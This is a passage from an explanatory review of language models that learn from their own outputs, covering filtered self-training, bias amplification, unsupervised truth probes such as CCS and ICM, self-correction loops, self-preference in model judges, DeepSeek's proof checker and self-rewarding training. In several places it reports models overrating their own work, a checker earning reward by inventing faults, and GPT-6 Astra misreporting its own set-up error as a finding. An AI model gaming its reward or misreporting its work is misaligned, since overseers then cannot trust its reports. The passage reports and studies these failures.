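One reason is that a strict filter leaves fewer examples. When δ is small compared with the random noise in the generated answers, halving δ removes up to 15/16 of the squared error inherited from the first model but roughly halves the number of accepted answers. If training updates every parameter, the stricter filter still helps as long as enough answers remain. If training updates only some parameters and freezes the others, as developers often do to save money, errors in the frozen parameters act as noise that the filter can't remove. This noise adds more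 error when there are fewer examples to average over, so as δ shrinks, the model's error first falls and then rises.

The filter also changes which questions the model trains on. If the model adds little noise to its answers, it gets within δ of the truth mainly on questions it already answers well, so it learns little from the accepted examples. With more noise, some of its answers to other questions fall within δ of the truth by chance, and training on those corrects it. Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of noise works best.

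Yi and colleagues could not have found this, because they fixed the inputs in advance and kept the same number of accepted examples for each. In their analysis, the filter's strictness affects only short-term gains and the speed of convergence. Sheen and Zhou draw inputs at random, so the filter can leave an unrepresentative set of inputs. They agree that repeated filtering can work, and prove that a tight enough filter shrinks the first model's error by a constant factor each round when training updates every parameter. Their results also mean a developer can't judge a filter only by how many of the accepted answers are correct.

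### Preferences that grow while the writing stays fluent

A model can also become more one-sided without becoming less fluent. Researchers call this bias amplification, and the sampling error behind the bell curve's collapse can't fully explain it. Suppose 55% of a model's articles lean politically right. If the next model simply learns the frequencies in a random sample of them, its expected share is also 55%. Chance will raise the share in some runs and lower it in others. If the share moves steadily in the same direction across many runs, there must be another cause, such as a training or generation method that favours whatever is already common.

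Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its own continuations of US political news. The model leaned further right with each cycle, according to a summary, also titled *Bias Amplification*, by Holistic AI, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers also found that different sets of the model's neurons accounted for collapse and for the growing bias, which suggests that the two have separate mechanisms.

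The first version of the paper reported that accumulating data and another method called preservation effectively reduced both collapse and the growth of bias. But Holistic AI's summary reports that neither method stopped the bias from growing, even when collapse was under control.

Later evidence fits the less hopeful account. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar news test on newer models and found that accumulation slowed the growth of the bias without reversing it. To simulate users who leave when a model serves them badly, they also cut the share of left-leaning articles among the prompts from 40% to 22% over three generations. They then had the model continue 1,000 articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and used a classifier to count the right-leaning continuations.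 As a control, they trained another model on real articles with the same changing mix.

| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned further each generation | Start | After three generations on real text | After three generations on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning continuations | 55.9% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Writing quality (0 to 3) | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.25 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 58.2% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

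The changing mix of articles accounts for about 4 points of the increase, and training on the model's own text accounts for most of the rest. Writing quality fell as the bias grew. Even when half of the synthetic text came from another language model, the right-leaning share in one test still rose from 62% to 72%.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also measured a second kind of bias, the gap between a model's accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems. This gap shrank over the generations, but overall accuracy fell as well. In a hypothetical case, a model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 50% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones would halve its gap. It would therefore appear to improve on a fairness measure based only on the gap, despite doing worse on both kinds of problem.

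Other results show more clearly that bias and quality can change separately. In a preliminary test, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse continuations, chosen only for writing quality. Quality rose from 2.28 to about 2.5, while the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63% to 61%. According to Hugging Face's summary of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studied models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies, demographic biases grew before performance declined on standard measures. This pattern is more worrying, because a developer who tracked only those measures would have had no warning of the growing bias.

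In Wang, Cai and colleagues' main experiments, the remedy that worked best on the news task reintroduced an external standard. The model wrote several continuations of each article, and a scoring rule favoured fluent ones that resembled what the human journalist had written next.

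## Finding true answers by their logical consistency

A model repeatedly trained on its own text can gradually lose what it learned from people. Some researchers have instead used a model's own judgements to recover what it learned. Language models learn to predict what people write, so a model may repeat a common misconception even when its internal activity distinguishes that misconception from the truth. Without an answer key, researchers cannot look for this distinction directly. But true answers must be consistent with one another, so several methods search for a logically consistent set of answers.

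### A probe for opposite answers

As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this:

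1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the last word doesn't give the two versions away.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number stands for the probability that the statement is true.

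Let p₊ and p₋ be the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions. Training changes the probe but not the model, and tries to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

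Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested what happened when they put absurd answers before the questions, such as one saying that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find information missing from the model's answers. But adding correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

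The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true", because outputs of 0 and 1 score as well as 1 and 0. The three-classifier formula had the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues avoided it by checking both readings against the answer key and reporting the better one. They also proposed a method that doesn't need the key. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" at opposite ends. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the end where the probe puts it is the false end. This relies on the model handling the word "and" correctly, and it helps only if the probe already separates true statements from false ones.

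### Other features pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from other ways of sorting questions into two groups, because any of them can achieve a perfect score. Suppose a probe answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to the rest. For an even question, it gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and for an odd question it does the reverse. The two outputs always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. This probe would answer "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" because each has 14 letters.

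Their second theorem shows that reversing any probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves a slightly corrected version of the loss unchanged. These reversals are symmetries of the check, like the saddle shapes that pass when a machinist compares three plates.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, the result depends on which pattern is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At first, the probes separated positive reviews from negative ones well. When the researchers added an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes now sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

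In a more realistic version, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the one at the end of the prompt. In another test, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't include her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while classifying other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

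Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The two methods made similar predictions, so most of CCS's success may have come from the paired statements and little from the consistency rule.

Adding more rules of logic could rule out banana and shed, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it would rule out the beliefs of a character. For example, someone who thinks the Earth is flat also thinks that "the Earth is not flat" is false. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs may be largely consistent. Burns had hoped there would be few enough of these sets to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too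 many.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement, that each label should be predictable from the others. Their method is called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It gives a set of true-or-false labels the score

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the program puts all labelled examples except one into the prompt and records the probability the model gives to the remaining example's label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The constant α, which usually starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts.

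Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check code, and hacking them means getting code to pass without doing the work. Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

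| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.99 | 4 | −6.0 |

The first row is the best of the consistent ones, but the last row beats it. If every label is "true", each is easy to predict, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to matter. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

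1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random. Repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to those already labelled. The program can also return to an old example and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the best score.
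5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on. With the standard settings, the program accepts a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor starting labels. When Wen and colleagues made every starting label wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

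They then trained Llama models from Meta on the finished labels and tested them on examples with known answers. The percentages below are accuracies.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on ground-truth labels | Training on crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 | – |
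| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | – | 65.5 |
| Telling which of two bloggers is male | – | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

On the last task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's performance.

Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a faster version of ICM, and used the labels to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. Another Claude model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons with known answers. On a benchmark with known preferences, the model trained on ICM's labels to judge responses was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, but more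 accurate than one trained on 512.

### Where the standard comes from

Wen and colleagues designed one task for ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

This failure helps explain why ICM succeeds elsewhere. ICM needs no labels for the task, but it starts with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. In the example with four statements, reversing every label creates no contradiction. ICM chooses the first row because the model has learned that people usually call honesty harmless and lying harmful. It could not have learned from ordinary usage that good poems mention the sun, because people don't use "good" that way. Pre-training is therefore a hidden source of standards, and logical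 consistency helps apply them to new cases.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns this explanation into a theory. It defines coherence as the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers together, and shows that ICM optimises something close to it. It concludes that the supervision is already in the pre-trained model, so the whole process resembles learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. Its guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model's expectations closely match the process that produces correct answers. This condition is essential because coherence alone, however measured, does not guarantee truth.

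How well pre-training meets the condition depends on the kinds of mistakes in the text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When all the errors of one type followed the same false rule, models of four sizes gave it only 43.5% to 48.8%. (The false solutions were slightly shorter, which accounts for most of the shortfall below 50%.)

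These results suggest that learning to predict text can filter out random errors more easily than systematic ones. If so, a misconception that many people share could survive pre-training, and ICM could then rate it as coherent. However, smaller models showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random, and in a separate experiment the 86-million-parameter model slightly favoured the correct solution over a single false rule.

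There may also be several coherent standards in the text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, partly because people hold different moral frameworks and find it hard to agree on an answer key. Because frameworks differ, the coherence of a set of moral labels doesn't show that its framework is better than another coherent one.

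### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. A user would need an answer key to know when accuracy had peaked and stop the program there.

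They also found that much simpler methods came close to the published results. One method has the model label some examples, puts the labelled examples into the next prompt, and removes contradictions after each round. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Even a prompt with a couple of randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so much of the improvement must have come from showing the model what the task looked like.

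The advantage of correct labels grew with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy from training on correct labels rose by about 10 percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods they tried didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They didn't test ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small training set mainly brings out what the model already knows, while a large one teaches it something new.

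A further problem is that the 90.9% result on TruthfulQA depended partly on the answer key. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule in use grouped the answers to each question by whether they were actually true or false. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't the seat of its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required all three to receive the same label, so a model that recognised one as wrong would automatically label the other two correctly.

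### When a consistent falsehood competes with the truth

Several of the same researchers then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried CCS, the repeated-prompting method and several other probes on data in which a method could pick up on something other than the truth. They didn't test ICM, but the repeated-prompting method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

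In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features were less prominent to the model.

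Political statements were harder still. The researchers used comments from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and another, unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately, to remove prominent features unrelated to truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this remedy on some of their data, and it did not change their conclusions.

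Two other tests dropped conditions that benchmarks usually satisfy. When the data mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In the second test, the methods had to spot malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The only method to do well was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a larger Llama model, it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. With a smaller model, the probe's figure was 67%. A few labels from an easy task can therefore help on a harder one, but not reliably.

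Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. If someone asked for statements to be labelled by factual accuracy and they were labelled by political leaning instead, the labels would still be confident and consistent with one another. The person could discover the mistake only by checking some of the statements in another way.

*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also bears on the prediction that a search for consistency could find a character's beliefs. The researchers had models play historical figures and used probes to measure how true false claims appeared inside the model. They compared falsehoods that the figure probably believed with other falsehoods on the same topics. According to a LessWrong post, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, role-play mainly changed the models' answers and left their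 internal representation of truth in place, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate truth from a character's beliefs. But the figure's own false beliefs still registered as less false than the other falsehoods, however the researchers induced the role, and some kinds of further training did change the internal representation. A probe that separates truth from a character's beliefs in one model may therefore fail after that model is trained further.

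## Language models that criticise and revise their own answers

The methods in the last section looked for true answers that a model's ordinary replies might not reveal. A simpler approach is to ask the model to check its reply. Developers usually do this in a loop:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A second prompt asks the same model to review the answer and list any problems.
3. A third prompt gives the model its own review and asks it to answer again.
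4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the review finds nothing wrong.

The model's parameters don't change while it criticises and revises its answer, so any improvement has to come from the extra text it writes. Researchers call this process intrinsic self-correction if the model reviews its answer without help from a person, a tool or an answer key.

### Revision with and without an answer key

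Early studies reported that a loop of self-criticism and revision made models much better at reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the loop ended, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not lower its score.

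Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with this help and then for two rounds without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the key deciding when to stop | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
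| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test, but accuracy also fell for the two other models in the study. A Llama 2 model's score on school maths dropped from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Random guessing could have produced most of GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense test. Each question has five options. If random guesses replaced the answers that the answer key showed were wrong, there would be four options left to choose from in the first round and three in the second. Two rounds of guessing would therefore correct half of the errors on average, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any self-criticism.

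Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. If a model is usually right, most of the answers it could change are already correct. GPT-4 started with an accuracy of 95.5%. To maintain that, it would have to correct its wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it changed its right answers to wrong ones.

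Two other apparent successes also had simpler explanations. In the first, a model had to write a text using every word on a list. The review prompt explained this requirement better than the original prompt, so the model was partly responding to clearer instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The second was debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on school maths, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

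### How a model comes to overrate its revisions

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far six models overrated their own work as they revised it. One task was translation into English from Yoruba and three other languages. Each model marked its own translations by subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. It accepted a revision only if it scored the new version higher.

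The main measure, bias, is the average of the model's score minus the true score. Ideally, people would supply the true scores, but Xu and colleagues mostly used a program that compares each translation with a human one. They also had a graduate student mark samples of the Yoruba translations from three models. By the student's marks, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 over ten rounds of revision, which is equivalent to overlooking one or two major errors per translation at the start and almost three by the end.

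An average can hide a lopsided pattern. A model that overrates two translations by 6 points each and underrates a third by 12 has a bias of zero, yet it overrates most of its work. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, distance skewness. With x₁, x₂ and so on for the model's scoring errors, it is

skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

where both sums run over all pairs, including each error paired with itself. It is 0 if the errors are symmetrical around zero and 1 if they are all the same size and in the same direction. For the three translations it is 1 − 72/96, or 0.25. GPT-4's skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69.

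In one example, a Yoruba sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but did not correct "rats" or the contradiction. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

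The translations became more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure, but they did not become more accurate. A reviewer who is influenced by fluency will see such a series of revisions as progress.

Part of the growth in bias would occur even if the model had no preference for its own style, because replacing a draft only when the new one scores higher selects drafts that the model has overrated. Suppose that every draft is equally good and that the model's scores are 5 points too high or 5 points too low at random. The model will then overrate its current draft by 2.5 points on average after one revision, and by almost 5 after ten. Xu and colleagues saw this kind of effect when models chose the best of several translations by their own scores. The bias of a small Llama 2 model was 8.75 with one translation and 20.9 with 32.

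The problem was less severe in larger models. Bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest Llama 2 model, while it kept growing in the two smaller ones. Accurate outside feedback helped more. Xu and colleagues used a separate program that had access to the human translation and gave the model the location, type and severity of its errors, but not how to fix them. GPT-4 then corrected "rats" to four-month-old mice that had been diabetic, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could already write a nearly correct translation, but its own reviews had not identified what to change.

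### Whether models favour their own writing

A model may overrate its own answers because it favours them or because it overrates answers in general. Counting how often a model prefers its own answers can't distinguish these causes, and it also makes strong models look biased when they correctly prefer their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a model prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the model was bad at answering.

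Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for questions that the judge had itself answered wrongly. They measured the probability that the judge would choose its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

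On a broad multiple-choice test, for example, a large Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%, a self-preference of 19.3 points. On a maths test, a small Llama model slightly preferred other models' wrong answers, giving them 37.6% and its own 32.9%. Over 37,448 comparisons that repeated the designs of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded the control. This excess was real on some tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it.

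One proposed remedy is to have the model reason at length before giving its verdict, which *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found reduced harmful self-preference. With the control applied, Roytburg and colleagues found the effect inconsistent, and in Qwen models such reasoning seemed to increase the bias.

For tasks with no single right answer, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two other models scored every answer out of ten, and a pair counted as equal if its average scores were within 0.25 points. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more so. Asking a judge to compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The scoring models are an imperfect standard, however, since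 they agreed with human experts on whether pairs were equal 79.8% of the time, on a set of deliberately close cases.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Each model tested ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced this bias. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

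These last results suggest that a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. A model's training shapes both its answers and the standards it judges by, so its answers tend to meet those standards. For someone who relies on self-criticism, it hardly matters whether the model recognises its own text. The large Qwen model would have favoured its own wrong answer over a right one in either case, and only about a third of the 62% came from the answer being its own.

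### Where checking is easier than answering

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer did not get it right in the first place. For some tasks, the reason is that an answer is easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,051 might divide it by one prime after another and succeed on the 23rd, which is 83, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes a single multiplication. A model that wrongly gives 1762 as the year De Luc published his thermometer experiments has no such calculation to do and must rely on the same memory again. Its review might turn up a conflict with another date it has learned, but otherwise adds nothing.

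Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this contrast into a measurement called the generation-verification gap. The model answers each question many times and then judges every answer. In the simplest version,

gap = accuracy of the answers it accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% among all the answers to 57% among those it keeps, and the gap is 17 points. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so accepting an answer doubles the odds that it is right.

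A positive gap makes filtering worthwhile, but not always revision. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its reviews correctly classify 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 76 right ones and 1 wrong one, so 98.7% of the accepted answers are right. But it also rejects 19 right answers and 4 wrong ones. If it changes all 23, the 19 right answers become wrong, and accuracy falls to 80% at best. Acting on every review therefore helps only if the reviews are more accurate than the original answers. The developer would do better to discard each rejected answer and have the model try again from scratch, because the model can then give the same answer again if it was right.

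Song and colleagues tested these ideas on several families of models. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and keeping only the answers it accepted as correct raised its accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On small sudoku puzzles, which are hard to solve but easy to check, 8.8% of the same model's answers were correct, compared with 25.8% of those it accepted. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, probably because even checking a finished grid takes more careful reasoning than they could manage.

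The gap also shrinks when models train on the answers they have accepted. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap on school maths fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of this training. The models' answers also became less varied, and a large set of attempts at the same question became less likely to include a right answer.

### What extra computation can add

Checking can improve an answer even when it adds no new facts, because a model can make mistakes in working out what follows from the facts it already has. The axioms of arithmetic fix the value of 83 × 97, for example, but a model can still miscalculate it, and a second calculation can catch the error. A reasoner who already saw every consequence of what she knew would gain nothing from checking.

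The second calculation is most useful if it takes a different route. The model might do the long multiplication, then work out 8,300 − 249. Suppose each route gives the right result 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and a wrong result is equally likely to be any of ten numbers. When the two results agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. But if the model has misread the question, both routes start from the same misreading, so the results can agree and still be wrong.

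Song and colleagues found a modest benefit from combining different kinds of check. They asked models for verdicts in three ways, including a choice between "Correct" and "Incorrect" and a score with written reasons. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each check alone produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three produced a gap of 3.7 points.

### Training a model to check proofs

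Mathematicians can often find the flaw in a proof they could not have written. Until recently, language models were poor at this, and often accepted proofs with obvious errors. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, including its own. The training worked like this:

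1. DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had a model write proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
3. Reinforcement learning trained a checker to list the problems in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score.
4. Mathematicians then rated the checker's reports, and those ratings trained a second checker to judge whether the reported problems were real.
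5. The first checker trained further, with the second checker's verdict as part of its reward.
6. A proof-writing model trained with the first checker's score as its main reward.

DeepSeek added the second checker because the first could earn full marks by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the faults it reported. The average quality of the first checker's reports, as scored by the second, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This rise is weak evidence on its own, because the second checker also supplied the reward.

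Before special training, the proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek therefore required it to write a review after each proof and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × review score

The review score depends on how close the model's mark for its own proof is to the checker's mark, and on whether its reasons are sound. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model marks it 0 and explains why, but nothing if the model marks it 1. A perfect proof with an accurate review scores 1. The model therefore scores higher if it admits a fault, and higher still if it fixes the fault before finishing.

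As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones. The checker examined each proof many times, and the system accepted a reported fault only if most of several further reviews confirmed it. The system gave a proof a 1 if no reported fault was confirmed, and it left out unclear cases. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

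Repeating a check helps catch flaws that the checker sometimes notices. If one check has a 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 independent checks will catch it. But if the checker never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it. Training the next checker on automatic labels is risky for the same reason. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

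DeepSeek got its best results by using the finished model as both writer and checker. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the most promising for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It could usually identify what was wrong with its proof when it failed to solve a problem.

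These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to criticise its own proofs and use the criticism. The model had no answer key while it worked on the competition problems, but it had already learned from the mathematicians' scores what counts as a valid proof and a real fault.

Newer models still judge their own work poorly on less clearly defined tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a sound review would have traced them to its own set-up.

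In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Revision could bring such work up to standard only if the models could identify its faults. If a model ranked its own draft above a better one, whether from bias towards its own work or from poor judgement of the task, it would have no reason to make the changes that would improve it.

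## Language models that train on their own grades

Some developers go beyond self-criticism and train a model on its own grades. They take the risk of reinforcing its mistakes because human grading is slow and expensive, and because people may not be able to grade models that outperform them.

### Two rounds of self-grading

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this kind of training. The researchers started with a pre-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on two sets of examples. The first contained 3,200 requests with good answers written by people. The second contained 1,630 examples of grading. To make these, the researchers had a model write a justification and a mark for each of several answers that people had already ranked. They kept the gradings only when the marks put the answers in the same order as the human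 ranking.

The grading prompt builds up a mark out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate Llama model wrote new requests, using some of the human ones as a guide.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. It graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the marks.
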